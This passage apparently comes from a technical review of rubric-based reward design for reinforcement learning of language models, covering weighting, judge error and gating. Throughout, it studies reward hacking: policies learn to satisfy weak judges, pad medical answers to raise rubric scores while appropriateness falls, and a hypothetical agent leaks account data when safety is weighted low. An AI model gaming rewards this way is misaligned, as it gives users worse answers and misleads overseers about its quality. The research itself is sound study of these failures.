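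*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight attempts at a programming problem that all earned zero. Four used up their length limit without running any code. A fifth stopped after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit, then committed to a flawed algorithm. A person reading these attempts would find two problems to fix, but GRPO gets no signal from any of them, and according to the paper, "no rescaling recovers it".

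How often a whole group gives no signal, and why, depends on the reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), only about 6.5% of groups produced a meaningful signal when the reward was sparse. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains the rubric writer as well as the policy, almost all groups with identical scores were ones where every response met every criterion. Neither finding covers a single criterion that all attempts fail while the total score still varies. That case is easier to overlook because the training reward can keep rising.

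If no attempt meets a criterion, changing its weight won't help. Developers can instead break the criterion into easier steps, so that attempts can earn different rewards, or train the model on successful examples first. Yang and colleagues trained on 3,000 successful runs before reinforcement learning, and credit most of their improvement to those examples.

### How the training formula changes a weight

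The same written weight can have different effects in different versions of the training formula. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first attempt earns nothing and the second earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). The advantages are the same if the second attempt earns both rewards, so the update doesn't reflect the extra success. The paper's method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results.

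Because of that order, it matters when the software applies the weights. *RVPO* (2026) notes that if the software multiplies a yes-or-no criterion by its weight before normalizing it separately, the normalization removes the weight. An essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 and an optional one with 0.3 would then count equally. Applying the weight after normalization preserves it, but its effect on the raw reward still depends on the group. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the reward's standard deviation within the group. A continuous reward that varies little among attempts at a task therefore gets a larger effective weight on that task.

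Paruolo and colleagues found that correcting a composite score's weights for correlation between its components can make some of the weights negative. A reader can spot and reject a negative weight in a published ranking, but in a reward it trains the model to do worse on something the designer wanted.

On mathematics problems, Olaleye and colleagues gave accuracy a weight of 1.0 and format 0.3, then removed the correlation between the two rewards before adding them. By their algebra, the weight applied to format turns negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55. Early in training the correlation was about 0.98, which changed the weights to 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The researchers stress that correlation is not always a distortion, and that it needs no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards.

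### How the judge changes a weight

Even in a plain weighted sum, a criterion's influence depends on how well the judge can tell success from failure. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's reward gain, Δ, as its average judge score when the output truly meets it minus its average when the output doesn't. They show that the criterion's effect on the expected reward is proportional to w × Δ, where w is its weight.

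For a yes-or-no judge that misses a fraction m of errors and wrongly flags a fraction f of correct cases, Δ is 1 − m − f, the same quantity that appears in the correction for measured error rates. Suppose the refund agent's judge misses 44% of safety errors, as one judge did in Claw-Eval, and makes no other mistakes. Δ for safety is then 0.56, so a weight of 0.2 acts like 0.112. Pasting the account log would raise the reward by about 0.038 instead of 0.02. Even with a safety weight of 0.5, pasting the log would lower the reward by only 0.016 instead of 0.06.

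An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can correct a diagnosis afterwards, but during training the policy responds to the uncorrected reward. The gain could also shrink as training proceeds if the policy learns to leak data in ways the judge tends to miss.

To fix this, Fan and colleagues tested rescaling the scores on two sets of ranked answers so that every criterion had the same gain. Their judges scored each criterion by the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". The researchers used the true labels to shift and rescale each criterion's scores so that answers that met it averaged 1 and answers that failed it averaged 0. They then measured how often the total score ranked a whole group of answers correctly, by the number of criteria each truly met.

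| Score from the Mistral-7B judge | PointRubric: before → after | RubricHub-6: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability difference | 75.30% → 70.26% | 14.87% → 12.39% |
| Yes or no | 31.41% → 30.70% | 2.30% → 3.01% |
| Probability | 74.58% → 71.70% | 13.45% → 12.57% |

Equalizing the gains lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, even though the researchers had labels that a real training run would lack. To explain this, they divide the difference in reward between two answers into three parts:

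Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain. G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the judge's remaining error. Equalizing the gains sets G to zero, but it requires dividing each criterion's scores by its Δ. If a judge barely distinguishes success from failure on one criterion, Δ is small, and the division magnifies the error in that criterion's scores.

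Unequal gains can also help. With the original scores on PointRubric, the Mistral judge correctly ranked 99.0% of pairs where the imbalance favored the better answer and 86.4% of those where it favored the worse one. This means that rescaling is a poor substitute for a judge that can detect the errors, though it doesn't mean that designers should leave a large imbalance alone.

Fan and colleagues also replaced equal weights with the benchmark's own importance weights, which lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and raised it in four. This is weak evidence against importance weights because the correct order of answers in their test depends only on how many criteria each answer meets, so a trivial criterion counts as much as an essential one.

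### The argument for keeping post hoc weights out

The case against using post hoc weights in a reward has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A reward weight is a price. It sets how much of one dimension the policy can give up for a gain in another.
2. Training finds cheap substitutes. If an easy criterion earns as much as a hard one, the policy will tend to learn the easy one.
3. Weights derived from errors go stale. Training changes the errors, so the weights soon describe a model that no longer exists.
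4. A score stops being independent evidence of quality once a model has trained on it.
5. Therefore, weights chosen after seeing a model's errors should stay out of the reward that trains it.

The arithmetic of a weighted sum determines how much gain on one dimension offsets a loss on another, though normalization and the judge complicate this. The claim that training finds easier ways to raise the total is empirical. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that training often concentrates on a much easier objective whatever the weights. Giving the harder objective a much larger weight can help, but training may still favor the easier one.

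Both premises apply to every weighted reward, including one whose weights experts fixed before any model ran. Weights proportional to error rates have a further problem, because they penalize losses least on whatever the model currently does best. A developer could answer this part of the argument by defending weights of 0.57 for completeness and 0.14 for safety as an acceptable trade-off without mentioning the error rates.

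One way to answer the objection about staleness is to keep measuring the errors and updating the weights, as *MetaRubric* (2026) and *Focal Reward* (2026) both do. Both papers note that weights fixed in advance also go out of date, because criteria the policy has mastered keep their share of the reward. The objection therefore applies most strongly to weights derived from errors once and then left unchanged.

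Any score used in training also loses its independence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which can differ from the rubric's aim. Post hoc weights add another problem because they carry information from the evaluation into training. Weights for three dimensions that must add up to 1 carry only two independent numbers, but separate weights for thousands of criteria could carry much more information.

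No published paper appears to state as a general rule that weights chosen for diagnosis should stay out of the training reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closest. It trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers, and the researchers designed a separate metric to detect excessive reliance on such features. Before training, the metric ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across both correct and incorrect answers. After training, nearly every answer scored close to 0.99 and was wrong. The metric shared features with the reward, so training raised both. The researchers conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors. Their rule covers how to choose a diagnostic but not where reward weights should come from.

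Several studies follow part of the rule. Lv and colleagues used a separate, larger judge for the final evaluation and never for the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and treats a growing gap between their grades as a sign of reward hacking. A new judge protects against errors specific to the old one, but not against a rubric that omits something important or weights it badly, unless the criteria also change.

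In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a diagnosis in training without letting it change the reward. Their model writes small web applications. The reward depends on whether an application runs and on penalties for the requirements it violates. A separate diagnosis identifies the code that probably caused each failure. In an application with a below-average reward, the update on that code is three times as strong as normal. In an above-average application, the suspect code gets the normal update and the rest gets 1.2 times as much, which limits how far training reinforces the mistake. The diagnosis affects where an update is strongest, but not which applications count as better. If all the applications in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, so the multipliers have no effect.

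Some evidence suggests that the choice of weights matters less than the argument implies. *RUBAS*, the safety training method for agents, compared fixed dimension weights with weights that a judge wrote for each task. Across three models, safety differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points and helpfulness by at most 1.0. *GRACE-DS* (2026), an environment in which a reward guides data science agents, tested 15 sets of weights on five tasks with one model. The end-to-end score was 0.521 with the default weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the others. Neither comparison included weights derived from the agent's own errors, so they don't show how much damage a safety weight as low as 0.14 would do.

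## What happens when a model is trained on a weighted rubric

The case against post hoc weights depends on training finding shortcuts that raise a weighted total. Researchers can test this by training a model on a rubric and then grading it with a measure not used in training. Two studies from 2026 did this with medical answers, and in both, the trained model scored higher on rubrics but gave worse answers by other measures. But rubric training has also produced gains on independent tests, including tests of agents, so the damage is not inevitable.

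### Learning to satisfy a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in four separate runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. The two runs in each field differed only in the judge, which was weak (GPT-4o-mini) in one and strong (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other. The reward was a weighted sum over criteria specific to each question.

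A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the answers on the same criteria, but its grades were never used as rewards. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

The researchers then measured how much of the apparent progress was real. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept:

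exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly accepted criteria

Suppose the training judge newly accepts three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models reject the second. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If one panel model had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure is cautious.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
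|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate alone doesn't prove that the policy is learning to fool the judge. Once real progress slows, judging mistakes will make up a larger share of the newly accepted criteria even if they are no more common than before. HealthBench provides better evidence because neither judge's training rubrics came from it. Under the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last check.

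Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by type of mistake. In 33% of cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another 21%, the answer merely touched on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

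### Higher rubric scores under a strong judge

A better judge reduced exploitation but did not keep the answers good. For the medical run with the strong judge, the researchers had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

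| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The training rubrics are a likely explanation. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, held 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a claim to be true, or something unwanted to be absent, held 8.6%. Over the training run, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from meeting 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. Multiplied by the weights, these changes are a gain of about 13.4 points and a loss of about 0.2. Because the second kind has so little weight, a model could become noticeably less accurate with almost no effect on its reward.

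This evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained only one model per configuration. They say experiments that reweight the rubric or add criteria for specific faults could establish the cause.

### Coverage and appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published four months later, reports experiments of both kinds. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers held out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

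Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and checked them more often, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

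The loss is real, but its exact size is uncertain because measurements vary heavily with the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician does (an F1 score of 0.62 against 0.65). Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. But two judges that compared medical answers without any rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

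The effect also varies by subject. The researchers trained separate models for four fields and scored their answers for appropriateness on four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and whether it avoids repetition. The score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

The test of edited answers in the previous section helps explain part of this pattern. In medicine, naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward almost a third as much as adding real substance did, compared with 13% as much in dialogue, 7% in writing and nothing in science. Medicine, where this shortcut raised the reward most, also had the worst damage. Appropriateness still fell in science because the model trained there added correct material that nobody had requested. The researchers leave open why writing improved.

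The premise therefore holds for only some rubrics. A developer can estimate the risk before training by making the same kinds of edits to an untrained model's outputs and checking whether the reward goes up.

### Changing one thing at a time

The study's most useful results for the question of weights come from medical training runs that each changed one part of the method.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
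|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one new criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of all criteria. They set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, these changes would have raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight from 13.5% to about 38%. The small drop in appropriateness is well within the variation between training runs.

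For the grouped version, a language model sorted each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. In an urgent case, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earned its combined weight only if the answer met every criterion in it. The wording of the criteria stayed the same, yet appropriateness rose by 8.9 points, about a third of what the weighted sum had lost. The overall score, a single rating from 1 to 10 that the judge gave after reading the whole checklist, recovered 38% of the loss.

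Grouping makes the reward for passing one criterion depend on the other criteria in its group. If a group has weight W and its criteria pass or fail independently, a small increase in one criterion's pass rate raises the expected reward by W times that increase times the product of the other pass rates. In a group of three criteria with a weight of 0.6, raising one pass rate by 0.1 adds 0.049 to the reward if the other two are at 0.9, but only 0.002 if they are at 0.2. In a weighted sum with equal weights, it would add 0.02 in both cases. The edited answers show the same effect, since naming an item raised the ordinary reward but left the grouped reward unchanged within the noise.

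The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. This gained little over plain grouping in medicine, but in science it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for plain grouping.

None of these versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1. They still add the groups together by weight, so an answer can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. ProRubric's answers also averaged 9,800 characters. Under the ordinary weighted sum, a penalty for drifting from the untrained model brought appropriateness back up to 49.3, but only when the penalty was strong enough to wipe out most of the gain in coverage.

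The last row of the table suggests that, besides summation, omissions from the rubric do damage, as Mahmoud and colleagues suspected. The new criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Giving it between a sixth and a third of the new total weight recovered 8.2 points, even though the reward was still a weighted sum. However, the criterion resembles the physicians' criteria so closely that the researchers don't count it as part of their method. The two remedies also work together, since ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1.

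A model trained to imitate example answers did better than every model trained with a reward. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each example was the best of six answers to a question, as judged by a rubric, so a rubric can be safe for selecting examples even when using it as a reward does harm. But imitation training also lowered the 8B version's score on a test of graduate-level science by 12 points.

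### What the controls mean for the choice of weights

Suppose a diagnosis shows that a model keeps missing the triage decision, and a developer responds by tripling that criterion's weight in the reward. The reweighting experiment suggests that this will achieve very little, but not that it will make things worse. So the study supports the rule against using diagnostic weights in the reward mainly by showing that they may be useless there, and provides less evidence about whether they are dangerous.

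Even that conclusion has limits. The researchers tried only one set of new weights, and they based it on the type of criterion rather than on a count of the model's errors. Tripling is also a modest change. In a rubric with four critical criteria and 26 ordinary ones, an answer can make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting three extra ordinary ones. If each critical criterion had a weight of 27, which the study did not test, no number of ordinary ones could make up for it, and the sum would behave much like a gate.

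Other experiments also found that moderate changes in weights have small effects. Gunjal and colleagues saw only minimal differences on 1,000 HealthBench questions when they included the rubric's weights or its pitfall criteria in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that three settings of the weight on its rubric reward gave retrieval scores within 0.38 points of each other, while having a model rewrite the query before searching raised the score by 2.09 points. The paper attributes the benefit to having a rubric in the reward, whatever its exact weight.

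### Rubric rewards that transferred

In several studies, the gains from rubric training persisted on tests that don't use the training rubric, so a weighted sum doesn't always teach a model easy substitutes for the intended behavior.

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts from ComplexConstraints, a set of writing and planning tasks with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria each. The reward was the fraction of criteria met, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. On new prompts from the same set, the model went from meeting 57.9% of criteria to 73.4%, about level with an untrained model roughly 60 times its size. It also improved on two benchmarks with other authors:

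| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (complex instructions) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The training prompts were all single requests, but the score that improved most was for remembering instructions over a long conversation, which rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. These figures come from a single training run.

The agent result is more relevant here. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, researchers trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks in a simulated computer-parts shop, where the agent could call 23 tools to look up orders, process returns and so on. The reward was again the unweighted fraction of criteria met. Besides the gain on unseen tasks from the same shop, reported earlier, the agent improved on three outside benchmarks:

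| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (calling functions) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The share of Toolathlon tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, so it became more reliable as well as more capable. The judge in training read only the agent's final response, so the agent could in principle have earned credit by claiming to have done things it hadn't. But the agent improved on three benchmarks with their own grading methods, so this is unlikely to be the main thing it learned.

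Training on criteria doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment with single instructions in which the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the average answer became a third shorter.

One plausible reason for the difference from the medical studies is that nearly every criterion in an instruction-following task restates something the user asked for, so meeting more of them makes the answer better. A medical rubric may list dozens of things worth mentioning, and an answer that mentions all of them can be worse than one that picks the right three. Mehta and colleagues also tested each criterion before training by editing a response so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too. That should make a criterion harder to satisfy with superficial wording. They read samples of answers before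 and after training and saw no systematic decline in quality, but they did not run a held-out test like the one for appropriateness.

These successes show that a compensatory reward can teach useful skills. But both studies gave every criterion the same weight rather than basing the weights on the model's errors, so the results don't establish that the choice of weights is harmless.

### Agent safety in RUBAS

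*RUBAS*, which uses four dimensions, is the closest test of dimension weights on agents. The researchers trained three models on 2,353 simulated tasks, most of them harmful requests. Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks, which mostly measures successful attacks, fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. Its accuracy on function calls also fell, from 83.7% to 79.5%, so the gain in safety came with a small loss of usefulness.

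Weights that a model wrote for each task worked about as well as fixed ones. Fixed weights gave slightly better safety results for all three models, and the researchers chose them for the main experiments after seeing this comparison.

Removing a dimension entirely, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero, had much larger effects on Qwen3-8B:

| Dimension removed | Safety score | Change in safety | Change in utility |
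|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | – | – |
| Final response | 72.1% | −12.0 | Almost none |
| Choice of tools | 78.4% | −5.7 | Almost none |
| Data passed to tools | 90.3% | +6.2 | −3.8 |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | Small gain | −2.1 |

Whether a dimension is in the reward matters more here than its exact weight, just as the single criterion on appropriateness changed the medical results when new weights did not. Removing the dimension for data passed to tools also shows why a safety score needs to be read alongside a measure of usefulness. An agent that stops making careful tool calls may look safer because it accomplishes less.

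Some features of the reward probably made it hard to exploit. Ordinary programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused, and violating a criterion marked non-negotiable gives the whole dimension a penalty score. The researchers also anticipated that a policy might skip its written reasoning to avoid breaking safety rules, so they subtract 0.6 from the reward when the reasoning before the final response is empty.

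RUBAS and CoreCraft are the only experiments in this section that train agents to use tools over several turns. All the evidence that rubric training makes outputs worse comes from single answers, mostly medical ones. Neither agent study compared a weighted sum with grouped criteria, so we don't know how much a weighted sum harms an agent. An agent has more opportunities than a chatbot to earn easy points, but its environment also allows more checks that don't depend on wording.

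### Gates on essential criteria

A gate prevents compensation directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply one to questions about images. They label each criterion as essential or additional and give it a score from 0 to 1. The reward is:

reward = content gate × format gate × weighted sum of all criteria

The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more get only partial credit. Otherwise it is 1. Additional criteria can therefore distinguish between good answers but can't make up for getting the main point wrong. The format gate is 0 if the answer repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages.

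Depending on the training data, a model trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than one trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The method includes several changes besides the gate, and the researchers did not test the gate separately.

*H²R* (2026) tests the effect of a gate on its own, in mathematics. Under its hard gate, a correct solution receives 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning process, and an incorrect one receives nothing. Accuracy was 45.65% with this gate, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with none. Those percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the hard gate's advantage could be only two or three problems. The effect on exploitation was clearer. The share of incorrect solutions that still scored at least three points for process was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and zero with the hard gate.

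The choice of which criteria to use as gates also matters. In the previous section's example, pasting logs raises the refund agent's completeness from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers its safety from 0.9 to 0.7. Suppose each dimension has one criterion and they pass or fail independently. If safety is a gate and the other two dimensions keep their relative weights, the average reward falls from 0.65 to 0.56, so training discourages pasting logs. If the reward instead requires all three criteria, it rises from 0.432 to 0.448, and training still encourages pasting them. As with a sum, the agent can earn more reward by making a common failure less frequent even if a rare one becomes more frequent.

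The main drawback of a gate is that it can leave a model with nothing to learn from, because GRPO needs attempts at the same task to earn different rewards. If an agent meets an essential criterion half the time, the chance that eight independent attempts all miss it is 0.4%. If the gate requires three such criteria, each met independently, an attempt passes 12.5% of the time, and the chance that all eight fail is 34%. A weighted sum would still give those attempts different rewards based on how many criteria they met.

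This happened in the medical experiments when the researchers put all the criteria into one group. In about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer earned the same reward. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found a similar lack of signal with a pass-or-fail reward for the final answer. Its rubric with partial credit gave the best results on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

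A strict reward can work better for a model that already succeeds fairly often. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and compared three rewards. The model scored 58.1 when trained with an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 with the fraction of criteria met, and 55.7 with a mixture of the two. It started at about 51, so many groups of attempts probably contained both successes and failures. The benchmark also counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward.

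Yu and colleagues soften the gate for hard questions by rescaling each criterion's scores within a group of attempts. If every attempt scores below the passing threshold but some come closer than others, rescaling raises the best one to 0.5, which counts as partial credit. If that attempt fully meets the other essential criteria, it can then pass the gate and give the model something to learn from. Rescaling can't help when every attempt scores zero.

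Gates also make judging mistakes more harmful. Lv and colleagues found that a strict gate removed most of the legitimate credit in their human-labelled cases, because one wrong rejection cancels everything that depends on it. Criteria that group several requirements can also be wrongly marked as met. Accepting an answer that meets only some of the requirements was the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found in their judges. A short list of essential criteria that a program can check avoids much of both problems. For the refund agent, the list might include the amount paid and the absence of other customers' data, with the tone of the reply left to the weighted sum.

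## Whether measured errors may ever change the reward

Even when the reward is gated on the essential criteria, a model will keep missing some of the ordinary ones. Under the rule against post hoc weights, the developer should not change the weights in response. The best argument for breaking the rule is that there is no special reason to think fixed weights are right, since experts choose them before anyone knows which criteria the model will meet easily. Weights adjusted to measured errors can shift the reward away from criteria the model has mastered and toward those it can still improve on.

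Several methods from 2026 change the reward weights in response to measured errors, with reported gains. Others use the same kind of diagnosis to choose hints, tasks or starting points, without changing the weights.

### How MetaRubric updates its weights

*MetaRubric*, from October 2026, is the most cautious version and aims to stop judges from giving credit for content that isn't there. When the researchers took 1,000 answers that a judge had accepted during training and deleted everything the relevant criterion required, GPT-5.4-mini still accepted 69.8% of them. The method therefore requires the judge to confirm that the required content is present and supported, and a small second model must be able to answer questions about the case from the response alone. It also changes the rubric's wording and weights as training proceeds.

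Each criterion has one of four severity levels: nice to have, should have, must have, or contraindication (something the answer has to avoid). In the HealthBench setup, their base weights are 4, 5, 6 and 8. The method also pairs every prompt with a copy in which one fact differs, such as the patient's age, and labels each criterion by how it changes between the two. Criteria with the same severity and label form a group, which shares an adjustment τ that starts at zero:

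weight = base weight × e^τ

Training runs in stages, and the weights stay fixed within a stage. At the end of each one:

1. A separate grading pass marks every criterion as met or missed on up to 96 recent answers. These verdicts play no part in the reward.
2. The software averages the misses in each group to get its error rate, L. It averages within each answer and case first, so that long rubrics don't dominate.
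3. Each group's adjustment moves in proportion to how far its error rate is from the mean, with η set to 0.1:

τ ← τ + η(L − mean L)

If a group fails 60% of the time and the mean is 40%, its τ rises by 0.02 and its weight by about 2%.

Three limits then apply. Among criteria with the same label, a more severe level must keep a higher weight than a less severe one. Each τ must stay within ±ln(6/5), which keeps a weight between its base divided by 1.2 and its base times 1.2. The adjustments must also average zero, so the update shifts emphasis between groups without raising all the weights together.

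The second limit matters most for the argument about trade-offs between criteria. The ratio of two weights can change by at most a factor of 1.44, which happens when one weight is at its maximum and the other at its minimum. The first limit is looser than it sounds because it doesn't apply across labels. A should-have criterion's weight can rise from 5 to 6 while the weight of a must-have criterion with a different label falls from 6 to 5.

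### Looser ways to follow the errors

Two other methods recalculate the weights for every group of attempts. *CompoWorld* sets each criterion's weight to 0.01 plus the fraction of attempts that miss it, regardless of how important the criterion is. *Focal Reward* multiplies each criterion's base weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P is the criterion's average score, in an average that counts the highest-rewarded attempts most. It then rescales the weights to keep their total the same.

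As a rough comparison, suppose each rubric dimension for the refund agent is a single criterion or group, with the usual pass rates of 0.80 for correctness, 0.60 for completeness and 0.90 for safety.

| Rule | Correctness | Completeness | Safety | Loss of safety that cancels a 0.01 gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| *MetaRubric*, one update | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
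| *MetaRubric*, at its limits | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.022 |
| *CompoWorld* | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.037 |
| *Focal Reward* | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Under the last rule, the agent would lose little reward by giving up safety, because its few safety errors give safety a small weight. That weight would recover if leaks became common, but slowly. With completeness errors still at 40%, safety wouldn't regain equal weight with completeness until the agent was failing 49% of its safety criteria.

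This matters less when every criterion is about equally important. In *CompoWorld*, a task succeeds only if the agent meets all its criteria, such as updating a record and sending the related notification. A rule that favors the least reliable step therefore at least directs training toward something the task requires.

### What the methods gained

Across three small models, *MetaRubric* beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. This result is useful because PubMedQA's scoring doesn't use a rubric. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, the accuracy score rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

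Those margins are smaller against better versions of GRPO. Dr. GRPO, which changes the update formula but not the rubric, comes within 1.2 points of the model with the 20.4-point gain. It also outscores the full method on HealthBench-Hard with Qwen3-4B, 13.28 to 13.02. With Qwen3-8B, the full method leads the best alternative on PubMedQA by 0.2 points, or one question out of 500.

Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the Qwen3-4B score on HealthBench-Hard by 3.17 points and the matching vision model's score on MMOral-OPG, a set of dental X-ray questions, by 4.40. When the researchers froze only one of the two, wording mattered more for the medical conversations and weights mattered more for the X-rays. The weights therefore probably contribute something, but each configuration had only one training run. With both frozen, the model scored 9.85 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 10.56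 of ordinary GRPO, even though it kept the evidence checks and the quiz. Either those parts lower the score without adaptation, or differences of this size are partly noise.

*Focal Reward* has the more consistent record. The version that starts from weights chosen by GPT-4o beat every fixed alternative in all 18 comparisons, on three models and six benchmarks. The alternatives included a gate and a rule that emphasizes an answer's worst criterion. It beat the best of them by an average of 1.3 to 2.5 points, and by about 1 point on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with fixed answers. Benchmark averages like these would not reveal an increase in a rare, serious failure, which is the main danger in the table above.

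The gain was smaller for agents. In *CompoWorld*, reinforcement learning with error-based weights improved on imitation alone by an average of 1.2 points, but performance on a banking benchmark fell slightly. The 1.2 points come from the whole reinforcement learning stage, so the weights alone may have contributed less.

There is also a negative result for a different rule, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which attempts disagree, not those they fail most. It does this only within categories, and every category keeps an equal share of the reward, according to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. A simplified version in *RuACT* (2026) multiplies a criterion's weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that meet it. The factor peaks at 1.5 when half of them do, and is 1 when all or none do. In *Rubric Dropout*, a medical model trained with POW3R scored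 lower on outside questions than a model trained with no intervention. Dropping a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step usually raised the score.

### Retraining on the finished rubric

If weights derived from a policy's errors are specific to that policy, they should be less useful for training another one. *MetaRubric* tests this by using the final rubric, unchanged, to train the original model again.

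| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Final rubric, no further changes | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full method with original rubric frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Ordinary GRPO with original rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Full method | 13.02 | 26.35 |

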